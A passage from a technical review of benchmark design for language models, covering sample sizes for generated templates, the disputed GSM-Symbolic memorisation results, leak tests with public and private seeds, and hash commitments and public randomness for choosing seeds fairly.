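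For a generator, $n$ is the number of templates. With the values assumed above and a shared seed, detecting a 3-point difference in the wider skill takes about 1,740 templates with one instance each, or 645 with ten. Adding more instances per template can't reduce the number of templates needed below 523. If the aim is only to compare models on the templates themselves, 100 templates with 13 instances each are enough. Few organisers will write 500 templates, so a small difference between two models on a generated benchmark usually applies only to that benchmark, not to the wider skill.

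Reruns can help more when comparing two models than when scoring one, because pairing cancels much of the difference between questions but none of the randomness in the answers. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that differences between tasks accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in a model's results on a code benchmark, depending on the model. Unlimited reruns would therefore reduce the standard error by at most 23%, and by less than 3% for some models. Wang found that when comparing two models, the noise from answers usually exceeds the noise from questions, so averaging several answers helps a lot. In the example, $C$ makes up 24% of the variance of one model's score but half the variance of a paired difference.

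*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 0.6% to 1.2% of variance to repeats, which appears to contradict Wang more directly. But that figure covers only shifts that affect a whole run. Randomness in individual answers would fall into the roughly 25% of variance the study leaves unexplained.

For a generated benchmark, a new instance is almost always better than a rerun, because it averages out $B$ as well as $C$. Reruns make sense when the organiser wants to measure $C$ or can't easily produce more valid items.

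The best number of instances depends on costs. If a template costs $k$ times as much as testing one instance, the most precise score for a given budget comes from

$$m = \sqrt{k\,\frac{B+C}{A}}$$

instances per template, with one run each. Suppose writing and checking a template costs $1,000 and the organiser tests 20 models. If an answer costs one cent, each instance costs 20 cents, so $k$ is 5,000 and the best number is about 61. If each attempt is a long agent task that costs $5, an instance costs $100, $k$ is 10 and the best number is about three.

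### Agent tasks

Agent benchmarks are expensive, so organisers tend to keep them small. Wang notes that leading ones often have fewer than 1,000 tasks and that Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, has fewer than 100. Wang argues that once models solve some of the tasks, a small agent test is as noisy as any other small test, even if its tasks are too hard to solve by guessing. Wang makes an exception for a famous open problem, where a single solution would be convincing. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found a wide spread of scores on identical tool-use tasks, which supports Wang's argument about noise.

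Even three runs can be too expensive. *DiscoGen*, which generates machine-learning research tasks, repeated its tests until each agent had three successful runs, but only in domains where this was affordable and feasible. Counting only successful runs helps separate the quality of an agent's solutions from its reliability, but it doesn't estimate what a user would get from a single new attempt, which may fail.

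With the variances assumed above, 300 attempts by one agent give a standard error of 4.2 points if they are three runs of 100 items, 3.9 points if they are three seeds for 100 templates, and 2.6 points if they cover 300 templates. An organiser who can't write more templates should at least use the extra attempts on new seeds. Getting more information from each attempt also helps. Wang criticises tests that return only right or wrong after hours of work, and criteria like PARAMETR-Bench's would give partial marks. The marks from one attempt depend on each other, though, so an analyst has to cluster them like instances of one template.

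A precaution that needs less compute is to try several seeds first on one model that is inexpensive to run. *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* (2025), a benchmark for planning how to make molecules, drew 15 candidate test sets with different seeds, ran a reference model on all of them and kept a set on which the model scored close to its average. This avoids a test that is unusually easy or hard for the reference model, but different items may be difficult for other models. An organiser could instead test every agent on one shared fresh seed and add more seeds only where two agents' scores are close. The organiser has to fix the rule for adding seeds in advance, because stopping as soon as a preferred agent is ahead amounts to picking a favourable seed.

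## Whether a lower score on new items shows memorisation

If a model does worse on new items than on old ones, it may have memorised the old ones. But the new items may be harder, or the difference may be due to chance. These explanations are difficult to separate, as the long argument over the GSM-Symbolic benchmark shows.

### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school arithmetic questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers. They grouped these into 50 sets, each containing one version of every template. They read ten versions of each template and re-examined any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. Of the 25 models they tested, 22 scored lower on the new versions than on the 100 originals. The median change was a drop of 5.9 points.

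| Model | 100 originals | New versions (average of 50 sets) | Standard deviation between sets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 3.6 points | −11.6 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 3.0 points | −7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 3.4 points | −5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 points | −0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 1.6 points | +1.5 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues cautiously concluded that GSM8K questions might have got into the models' training data. They also drew a bolder conclusion, that language models of the time could not really reason and instead imitated solution steps they had seen in training. Both conclusions depend on the drop being too large to be chance and on the new questions being no harder than the originals. The researchers tried to avoid making the questions harder by choosing number ranges close to the original values.

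They also tried changing only the names or only the numbers, and scores stayed closer to the original when only the names changed. Memorisation would explain this, because a remembered answer is still right when the names change but wrong when the numbers change. Harder arithmetic would explain it equally well, since new names don't affect the arithmetic.

A more direct check would be to count how often a model gives the original question's answer to a new version. If the answer to the original train question is 203 km, and the model outputs 203 km when the new numbers give 175 km, it has probably memorised the original answer.

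### Was the drop larger than chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the drop could be due to chance with a one-sample t-test, which compares an average, here the score across the 50 new sets, with a fixed number. They treated the score on the originals as that fixed number, although it comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of its own. For Phi-3.5-mini, that error is about 3.2 points, while the average across the new sets has a standard error of 3.38/√50, or 0.48 points. The drop of 5.9 points is 12 standard errors if only the error on the new sets is counted, but 1.8 if both are included, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

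The ICLR Blogposts article that criticised the paper used Fisher's exact test, which allows for the uncertainty in both scores. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. The article then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether scores generally moved in one direction. It included only seven models at a time because related models tend to behave alike. The p-value was 0.047 for a selection of the largest models and 0.078 for a selection of the smallest, which is weak evidence of a general drop. Even this may overstate the evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be easy, every model would seem to get worse.

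Fisher's test has the opposite fault from the t-test, because it treats the originals and the new versions as unrelated questions. They share templates, and a template that is hard in one set is usually hard in the other. A simple way to account for this is to treat the originals as a 51st set and measure how far their score lies from the average of the other 50. The distance is 1.7 standard deviations for Phi-3.5-mini, which could easily be chance, and 3.3 for Phi-2, which is hard to explain by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues pointed out that the original score was often more than one standard deviation from the average, but about one set in six would be that far above it by chance.

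Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, handled the shared templates more thoroughly. They ran 20 of the open models again and fitted a mixed-effects model to each one's answers:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v_{ij} + u_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance of a correct answer to version $i$ of template $j$, and $v_{ij}$ is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version. The term $u_j$ lets each template have its own difficulty, so $\beta_1$ measures the effect of being a new version within the same template. To find out how uncertain $\beta_1$ was, the researchers drew 100 templates at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation. They did this 2,000 times for each model.

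Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the drop was significant for eight. With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one false positive is likely even if nothing has changed. After a Holm–Bonferroni correction for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant. Its odds ratio, $e^{\beta_1}$, was 0.23, so if it had a 75% chance of solving the original version of a template, its chance on a new version would be about 41%.

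The other 19 models, even the 12 without a significant result, may also have been affected. The average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points, close to the median in the original study. With only one original question per template, a single model's drop has a standard error of around 3 points, so a real drop would have to be 8 or 9 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The test would usually miss a typical drop of 5 points, so the results are inconclusive for most of the models.

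The rerun also exposed what look like mistakes in the original table of scores. For five pairs of models, the table gives a base model and its instruct version (the same model after extra training to follow instructions) identical averages and standard deviations on the new versions, which is very unlikely for two different models. Gemma-7b, in one of these pairs, drops 24.4 points in the table but went from 48.0% to 47.7% in the rerun. Llama3-8b, in another pair, gains 13.6 points in the table but went from 55.0% to 47.4% in the rerun.

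Długosz and colleagues suggest that such differences arose mainly because the model files had changed since 2024. Copying seems a better explanation, because in all five pairs the shared score is within five points of the score they measured for the instruct version, and it is usually much further from the base version's score. If so, data errors produced two of the four significant results in the ICLR Blogposts article, including the only significant improvement.

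Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to the statistical criticism in the final version of their paper. They concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a school arithmetic question should get every version right, so a model that gets some versions wrong doesn't understand it. They show that Gemma-2-9b sometimes solved a question but failed it when only the names were changed. This is fair evidence that the model was unreliable, but not of memorisation, because a model that makes occasional careless mistakes would do the same.

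### Were the new questions harder?

People who write questions tend to choose convenient numbers. For a train question, they might choose 60 km/h for 2 hours, while a generator is just as likely to produce 83 km/h for 7 hours. The second question could be harder even for a model that has memorised nothing.

The example template in the GSM-Symbolic paper can't reproduce the question it was based on. In the original question, a child has 62 toys and the answer is 14, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200.

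The ICLR Blogposts article estimated how much longer numbers could lower accuracy. It measured how two models' accuracy on simple additions fell as the numbers got longer, then applied the result to the three calculations in the toy question. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover one template out of 100, and the number ranges in the others may be better chosen.

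Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they widened the ranges slightly to get enough versions of each template, but argue that the arithmetic was still easy. They checked the equations that Gemma-2-9b-it wrote in its answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. This small difference compounds because a question usually takes several calculations. If a question takes four, and any error makes the answer wrong, the model would avoid arithmetic errors on $0.989^4$ = 95.7% of the originals and $0.983^4$ = 93.4% of the new versions. Arithmetic would then account for about 2.3 points, which is less than a third of the 7.9-point drop in the original study but about two thirds of the 3.4-point drop in the rerun.

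Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in all the questions. The new versions contained systematically larger ones, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.12. This means that for some cut-off, the share of numbers below it is 12 percentage points higher in the originals. They then measured the load of numbers in each question by adding up the logarithms:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

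The train item with 64, 1 and 28 has a load of 3.3, and the one with 14, 9 and 77 has a load of 4.0. Making one number ten times larger adds 1 to the load.

When $\gamma$ was added to the equation for the eight models with a significant drop, larger numbers were associated with more wrong answers in four of them. The effect of being a new version was no longer significant in four, though not exactly the same four. However, an effect can lose significance while barely changing in size. Gemma-2b's odds ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, so larger numbers explain little of its drop. They explain more of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini, whose odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, and none of it for Gemma-2-9b, whose odds ratio went from 0.43 to 0.40.

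In a second experiment, the models wrote short Python programs, and a computer ran them to do the arithmetic. Phi-2 then scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions, so its 20-point drop disappeared. Długosz and colleagues conclude that Phi-2 could reason about the questions but was bad at arithmetic. That is probably right, but it doesn't rule out memorisation. Most of Phi-2's drop had remained after the correction for larger numbers, and its score on the originals hardly changed when a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2 may have memorised some of the original answers, which would have hidden its weak arithmetic on those questions.

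The researchers also reworded the eight solved examples that appear before each question. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the four alternative prompts. The standard wording may prompt a model to recall familiar solutions, or the models may be sensitive to format. For Llama3-8b, the alternative prompts were too disruptive to tell. Its score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% with one of them, largely because it often gave no answer. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for the drop except patterns learned in training.

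Unequal difficulty also affects benchmarks whose authors tried hard to avoid it. For *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues wrote 230 small generators, half based on problems from the MATH benchmark and half on problems from the programming site LeetCode. They adjusted the difficulty of each generator by hand. In both halves, all 33 models on their leaderboard scored lower on the new versions than on the original problems. The researchers attribute this to the original problems having appeared in the models' training data, and report no significant increase in calculation errors.

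One of their examples suggests another reason. The original problem has a right triangle with sides of 10 and 24, so the third side is 26. The generator draws both sides at random between 5 and 30. It can give sides of 16 and 10, which are no larger than the original numbers, but the third side is then the square root of 356, which is not a whole number.

The LeetCode half gives further reason to doubt that memorisation caused most of the drop. Hong and colleagues chose LeetCode because they had to rewrite its programming problems as mathematics questions, which the models were unlikely to have seen. If memorisation were the main cause, the drop should have been much smaller on these questions than on the widely copied MATH problems. But averaged over the 33 models, the drop was 9.9 points on MATH and 9.8 on LeetCode. The models might still have remembered answers to LeetCode's published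 examples, but a difference in difficulty between the original and new items seems a simpler explanation for such similar drops.

### What survives of the original claim

Many small open models from 2023 and 2024 scored about 5 points lower on the new GSM-Symbolic questions. Two groups measured this separately, although on the same questions. Part of the drop probably comes from larger numbers in the new questions, and memorised patterns remain a plausible cause for a few models. The results don't support a general claim that language models couldn't reason, especially as GPT-4o and o1-mini showed negligible drops at most.

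Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most striking result from a different change, adding a clause that was meant to be irrelevant. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on questions like this.

A retest in March 2026 used GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with extra clauses weren't available, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. The large drop appeared again. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose added clause a sensible reader might take into account, which left 117. On these, accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

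So the models had mostly been making reasonable guesses about unclear questions. With only 117 questions, the retest could have missed a real drop of a few points, but not one of 30 points. It can't show whether the models had memorised the GSM8K originals, because it left them out and only compared new versions with and without the extra clause. Even if it had included the originals, scores on them could have been only slightly higher, because the models already answer nearly all such questions correctly.

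### Comparing public and private seeds

In GSM-Symbolic, people wrote the old questions and a program produced the new ones. A better design uses one generator for both. The organiser draws two lists of seeds at random, publishes the items from one list and keeps the other list private. Because the same program made both sets with the same settings, they can differ in difficulty only by chance. Models trained after publication then take both tests. If they score higher on the published items by more than chance would explain, the most likely reason is that they saw those items in training.

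PARAMETR-Bench, the framework for testing agents on physics data, is running such an experiment. It has four public and four private seeds. Each seed produces one version of each of four tasks:

- finding how the brightness of certain pulsating stars depends on their period
- measuring how fast the universe is expanding
- working out an unknown particle's mass from simulated detector data
- reading the frequency of a power supply from a looping curve on a screen

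In May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro took both tests at the hardest setting. A language model judge marked about 1,900 criteria for each model on each set of seeds.

This experiment tries to get test items into training data, which most organisers try to prevent. The developer published the public seeds together with the images, tables and correct answers they produce, because a web crawler is more likely to copy finished files than to run a generator. The models tested in May were trained before publication, so their scores are only a baseline. The developer plans to return to the experiment after about a year, so the first real comparison is due around mid-2027.

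The 1,900 criteria make the experiment look larger than it is. They come from 16 task versions (four tasks with four seeds each), with about 119 criteria per version, and an early mistake can spoil most of what follows. An agent that misreads the galaxies' redshifts, for example, will also get the expansion rate wrong. Agents also change their approach from seed to seed, and whether an approach works can decide dozens of criteria at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened images 48 times for one version of the looping-curve task and far less often for others.

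### How large a gap has to be

Miller's formula for sample size, solved for the difference instead, gives the smallest gap that a test has an 80% chance of finding at the 5% significance level. If each set has $n$ independent items and a model without any leaked answers would get a share $p$ of them right, the gap must be at least about

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both scores. With $p$ = 0.7 and $n$ = 1,000, the square root is 0.0205 and the gap is 5.7 points. With $n$ = 100, the gap is 18 points.

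A gap can also be expressed as the share of public items that a model has memorised. Memorising a share $m$ of them raises the model's accuracy on the public set by $m(1-p)$, where $p$ is its accuracy without memorisation. If $p$ is 70%, a gap of 5.7 points means the model has memorised about 19% of the public items.

| Items in each set | Smallest gap found 80% of the time | Share of public items memorised |
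|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.1 points | 60% |
| 300 | 10.5 points | 35% |
| 1,000 | 5.7 points | 19% |
| 3,000 | 3.3 points | 11% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 6% |

A small test can therefore detect only very large leaks. But generated items are easy to produce, so the larger sets are realistic for short questions. If both sets use the same templates, differences between templates cancel, and the test can detect a smaller gap. With the variances assumed in the previous section, 1,000 items in each set could detect a gap of about 3.8 points.

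Harder items also make memorisation easier to detect, because memorised answers raise a model's score more when it can't solve the items. With 1,000 items in each set, a model with a true accuracy of 90% must have memorised about 38% of the public items before the test is likely to detect it. The figure falls to 8% at a true accuracy of 30%, and to 4% at 10%. An organiser looking for leaks should therefore use a harder setting than one who wants to compare models.

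If the 1,900 criteria in PARAMETR-Bench were independent, the smallest detectable gap at 70% accuracy would be about 4 points. Nobody has published the correlation between criteria in the same task version, but if it is 0.3, the 1,900 criteria contain about as much information as 52 independent ones, and the smallest detectable gap rises to around 25 points. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it would be about 15. These figures are rough because the formula works poorly with only 16 task versions, but four seeds are clearly too few to detect anything except a very large effect. With a correlation of 0.3, detecting a gap of 5.7 points would take about 76 seeds in each set. The developer, who works independently, says cost kept the number of seeds low.

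An organiser who tests many models should also expect false alarms. If four new models have memorised nothing and their results are independent, there is still a 19% chance that at least one will show a gap that is significant at the 5% level. It helps to decide in advance which models and which comparison will count.

### How older models correct for unequal difficulty

Two sets from the same generator can still differ a little in difficulty, especially if they are small. Models trained before publication can measure this difference, because they can't have memorised either set. Suppose the older models average 68% on the public set and 71% on the private one, while a new model scores 77% and 73%. The new model's gap is 4 points in favour of the public set. But the public set was 3 points harder for the older models, so the best estimate of the effect of publication is 7 points:

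$$\text{effect} = (77 - 73) - (68 - 71) = 7.$$

GSM-Symbolic had no such baseline, since every model in the study could have seen GSM8K.

The correction adds the older models' own noise, so it doesn't automatically make the test more sensitive. Suppose there are $k$ older models with about the same accuracy as the new one, and the results of any two models on the same item have a correlation of $r$. The smallest detectable gap becomes

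$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}\,(1-r)\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, because Wang's comparison of paired and single standard errors implies that value. With one older model, the last two factors multiply to 1, so the detectable gap stays at 5.7 points for 1,000 items. With four older models, as in PARAMETR-Bench, the gap falls to 4.5 points. Adding more models can't reduce it below 4.1, because the new model's answers are also uncertain.

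This method assumes that whatever made one set harder for the older models also makes it harder for the new one. That assumption becomes less safe as models improve. A difference in difficulty that changes the score of a model near 70% by 3 points may change the score of a model at 95% by less than 1 point, because the second model is already close to the maximum. Subtracting 3 points from that model's gap would then falsely indicate a leak. Comparing odds, as Długosz and colleagues do, is safer than comparing percentages, and choosing older models whose scores are close to the new model's is better still.

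### What it means to find no gap

The developer of PARAMETR-Bench would take equal scores on the two sets as evidence that generated tasks can withstand even deliberate publication. But the scores may also be equal because the sample is too small to show a difference. Or the published files may never have reached the training data, or may have appeared there too few times to matter, as with the first ten copies of MATH in the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues.

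Comparing scores on different seeds can't detect whether a developer trained a model on the generator itself. PARAMETR-Bench's code is public, so a developer could train on other seeds, which would raise both scores and leave the gap at zero. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, comparing the two halves of the benchmark would have shown a gap of only 0.6 points and missed a gain of 21. Only unfamiliar templates or outside tasks could reveal such training.

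## Who knows the seed and when it is published

Anyone who has the generator, its settings and the seed can produce the whole test, including the answers, so an organiser has to decide who learns the seed and when. The four usual arrangements differ in whom outsiders have to trust.

| Arrangement | Whom outsiders must trust | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent public seed | Developers, not to train on the items | The items and, if the organiser saves the models' answers, every score |
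| Permanent private seed | The organiser, and everyone who has handled the items | Very little beyond the generator's code, if that is public |
| Seed drawn after developers freeze their models | Whoever draws the seed, and whoever makes sure the models stay frozen | Items and scores, as soon as the seed is out |
| Private seed, published and retired after scoring | The organiser, until publication | Items and scores of past rounds |

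A benchmark with a permanent public seed is the easiest to check, but its items are also the easiest for models to memorise. If the seed is permanently private, outsiders can't tell whether a bug in the answer key lowered a model's score by 5 points, or whether someone passed the items to a developer.

Drawing the seed after developers freeze their models is the strongest arrangement, because nobody, including the organiser, knows the items while the models can still be changed. This suits a contest with a deadline. A leaderboard that adds models all year would need a new seed for each one, so it may be better to keep one seed private for a few months, then publish and replace it. Scores from different rounds then come from different items, which makes them harder to compare.

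### VNN-COMP: new tasks after the deadline

The established example of using new items after submission is in a neighbouring field. VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, compares programs that try to prove facts about neural networks. A typical task gives the program an image classifier, one image and a limit on how far each pixel may change. The program has to prove that no change within the limit alters the classification, or find one that does. In recent years, programs have earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

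In VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification, a team could do well by tuning its program to the exact tasks. To discourage this, the organisers in 2021 encouraged everyone who proposed a benchmark to supply a script that could generate new random tasks for the final run (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)*). Random tasks became mandatory in 2022.

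The programs are frozen, because teams hand them over and the organisers run them on rented Amazon machines. Teams also had to choose their programs' parameters before the final test sets became public, according to the reports on two of the contests (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*; Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

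Official documents confirm only part of the current rule. The contest's 2026 website has an instruction for people who propose benchmarks to "include seed-based instance generation". According to the announcement, Wooding (2026), *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, procedures would be similar to those of the previous couple of years, and 30 June was the date for teams to finalise their scripts and for the organisers to start running them. But the website doesn't specify who picks the seed or when, and the rules in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, don't mention a seed. An unofficial guide on a personal website, *Verification Benchmarks and Evaluation*, describes teams testing their programs with a known seed before the organisers run everything with a fresh one, which fits the official accounts.

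How much a new seed changes also depends on the benchmark. In a benchmark from the aerospace company Collins, a script picks random points from a data set and builds a new task around each. Another, safeNLP, selects 1,080 tasks at random. But the well-known ACAS Xu benchmark, about networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, consists of 186 fixed combinations of network and property, so a new seed cannot add any. Kaulen and colleagues also list a benchmark on power grids that comes with a fixed seed.

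Even when the tasks are new, teams know the kind of task in advance. In 2022 they could tune their programs to each benchmark and, in practice, to each network. Brix and colleagues note that some programs are so optimised for one year's benchmarks that running them on another year's doesn't measure progress meaningfully. As with language models, a fresh seed here doesn't stop teams from tuning to the kind of task.

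Some competing teams also write benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team, which won in 2025 and 2026, proposed several of the benchmarks in those years and presumably knows them better than its rivals. This is unlikely to explain its success, since it also won in 2021 and 2022 and enters every benchmark. Still, a language-model developer who had written the generator would have an advantage even with a fresh seed.

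Organisers of language-model benchmarks can only partly copy VNN-COMP. If a model's weights can be downloaded, organisers can record a hash of the files before drawing the seed. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, so outsiders have little evidence beyond its version name that it hasn't changed.

### Tests that expire without a seed

ArxivRoll, the framework behind ArxivRollBench, builds a new test from recent scientific articles every six months and uses each test only once. The articles protect the test because they are too new to be in the models' training data. The program also makes some random choices when it turns an article into questions, but a new seed would not give the same protection to a test built from old articles.

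Under the LLM Olympiad, a 2026 proposal, developers would submit their models before anyone outside the organising team saw the problems. All the models would take the same test, and the organisers would then publish the problems so that others could check the results. The Model Checking Contest (2026), for programs that check the designs of other systems, already keeps its selected problems confidential until all teams have submitted their tools.

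Neither ArxivRoll nor the Olympiad needs a seeded generator, so both can include questions that no template could produce. But whoever prepares a sealed exam knows the questions in advance and could leak them. Using a generator with a seed drawn after the deadline avoids this risk, because the questions don't exist until the seed is drawn.

### Picking a favourable seed

An organiser who controls the seed can try several and publish the one with the most convenient result. Suppose a model's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of $n$ seeds will exceed the model's true average by

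$$\text{expected gain} = 3\,e_n,$$

where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Seeds tried | $e_n$ | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 points |

Reporting the best of 20 seeds therefore overstates the model's score by about 5.6 points on average, even though every published number is correct. Someone who wants to make one model look better than another can pick the seed with the largest gap in its favor. If both scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.5, the gap also has a standard deviation of 3 points, so picking from 20 seeds widens it by about 5.6 points on average.

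Exact replication would reveal only part of this. The best seed usually has both easy items and lucky answers, and only the luck disappears when someone reruns the items. With the variances assumed earlier for instances (0.04) and runs (0.05), the items account for 44% of the variation between seeds. A replicator who used the published seed would find an advantage of about 2.5 points instead of 5.6, and might attribute the difference to noise. On a fresh seed the whole advantage would disappear, but that drop could look like memorisation.

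Organisers can have an honest reason to try several seeds. *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* reports trying 15 seeds to find a typical test set for its benchmark. If an organiser publishes only the final seed, though, readers can't tell whether the organiser searched for a typical test or a flattering one. Choosing a conventional number such as 42 makes a search less likely, but the organiser could still keep that seed and change the order of the templates until the result looked right.

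### Committing to a seed in advance

A hash lets an organiser fix the seed before testing without revealing it. The procedure has four steps.

1. The organiser publishes the generator's code, the settings, the scoring rule and the list of models.
2. The organiser chooses a seed and a long random number $r$, and publishes $\text{SHA-256}(\text{seed}, r)$.
3. The organiser tests the models and saves their answers.
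4. The organiser publishes the seed and $r$. Anyone can now compute the hash, compare it with the published one, regenerate the items and rescore the answers.

If the organiser switched to another seed after seeing the scores, the hashes in step 4 wouldn't match, because no known method can find a second seed and random number with the same hash. The code and settings also have to be public or covered by their own hash, because the same seed would produce a different test if either changed.

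The date of the commitment matters as much as the hash, and a hash alone doesn't prove when the organiser committed to the seed. The organiser can prove the date by posting the hash somewhere they can't edit, such as a public archive or a mailing list with many subscribers.

An organiser who commits to a seed can still cheat in two ways. If they already have access to the models, they can test the models on 20 seeds in private and then commit to the best seed. Preventing this requires a seed that the organiser doesn't choose. The organiser can also publish 20 commitments in different places and later mention only one, but this fails if everyone knows where to look for the commitment.

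### Drawing the seed from public randomness

SMT-COMP's *Participants* page for 2007 shows an early solution. SMT-COMP is a contest for SMT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. In 2007 each entrant supplied a number, and the seed for selecting the formulas was the remainder when the sum of these numbers was divided by $2^{30}$. One team supplied 42 and another 1,548,658,345. The organisers also entered two solvers, but the numbers for those were left out of the sum.

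When the seed is the sum of numbers supplied by the entrants, no entrant can control it without knowing everyone else's number. The last entrant to choose can therefore set the seed if the other numbers are already visible. For example, if those numbers add up to 1,000, the last entrant can get a seed of 5,000 by supplying 4,000.

The current rules remove this weakness. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, add to the sum a number that nobody knows before the deadline. They take the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index on a day after teams have submitted their final solvers, multiply it by 100 and drop any decimals. An opening value of 20,345.67 would add 2,034,567. The stated aim is to guarantee that the organisers can't manipulate the seed for or against any solver. In an earlier SMT-COMP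 timetable, entrants supplied their numbers by 13 June and their final solvers by 27 June, and the organisers read the index on 30 June.

The seed determines which formulas the contest takes from a public library. It also controls a program that slightly scrambles each formula so that solvers can't recognise it by its wording. A generator could use the same kind of seed to create new items instead of selecting existing ones.

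Other contests are less strict. The Confluence Competition (2026), for tools that analyse systems of rewriting rules, selected its problems with the seed 401, whose three random digits came from named people. This spread the choice among several people, but the last person could have chosen among ten seeds if they knew the first two digits. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, picking the best of ten would raise a score by about 4.6 points on average. For a 2026 contest in pseudo-Boolean solving (logic problems with weighted yes-or-no variables), CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* (2026) gives the seed as 2026 and provides the selection program. Using the year leaves little room to pick a favourable seed, but any entrant could have guessed it.

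SMT-COMP can let everyone know the seed at once because its solvers are already frozen. An organiser who wants to test hosted models over several weeks needs a seed that stays secret for a while but that nobody has picked. Combining a commitment with public randomness achieves both:

$$\text{seed} = \text{SHA-256}(r, b).$$

Here $r$ is the organiser's long random number and $b$ is a public number that doesn't exist yet, such as a future stock index value or national lottery result. The organiser first publishes the hash of $r$ and names the source and date of $b$. When $b$ appears, the organiser computes the seed, tests and scores the models, and then publishes $r$. The organiser couldn't have tried out seeds because $b$ was unknown when $r$ was fixed, and outsiders couldn't have worked out the seed because $r$ was secret. An organiser who dislikes the result can still abandon the round and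 blame a technical fault, but everyone will see that the hash was published and $r$ was not.

No well-known language-model benchmark appears to do any of this, although a smaller one may. BeyondBench, for example, used conventional seeds such as 42. The procedure is technically simple and takes only a few lines of code and some waiting.

### Guessing a hashed seed

Although a hash can't be reversed, anyone can find a small seed from its hash by trying candidates. If an organiser chooses seed 1 and publishes its SHA-256 hash without hashing a random number along with it, the hash begins with 6b86b273. Anyone who computes the hashes of 1, 2, 3 and so on will find a match on the first attempt.

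Many programs use 32-bit seeds, of which there are about 4.3 billion. A computer that tries 10 million hashes a second can test them all in about seven minutes. The Confluence Competition used a three-digit number, which has only 1,000 possibilities, but the contest had no need to keep the number secret. The random number $r$ prevents this kind of guessing. If it has 128 bits, there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take more than a billion billion years.

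However, $r$ protects only the hash. If the seed is short and the generator is public, someone can work out the seed from the test items. Suppose the first item is about a train that travels at 14 km/h for 9 hours and then goes another 77 km. The train template has 100,000 possible items, so about 43,000 of the 4.3 billion seeds produce this item first. On average, fewer than one wrong seed also produces the right second item, and after the third item, almost certainly only the true seed remains. The person can then generate the rest of the test with all its answers.

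Complex generators make the search slower but not impossible. If producing an item takes a thousandth of a second, trying every 32-bit seed takes about 50 days on one processor, or 72 minutes on 1,000 processors. A seed of 128 bits or more makes the search infeasible, as long as the program uses all of it. Some libraries first shorten the seed to 32 bits, which makes the search as easy as it is for a 32-bit seed.

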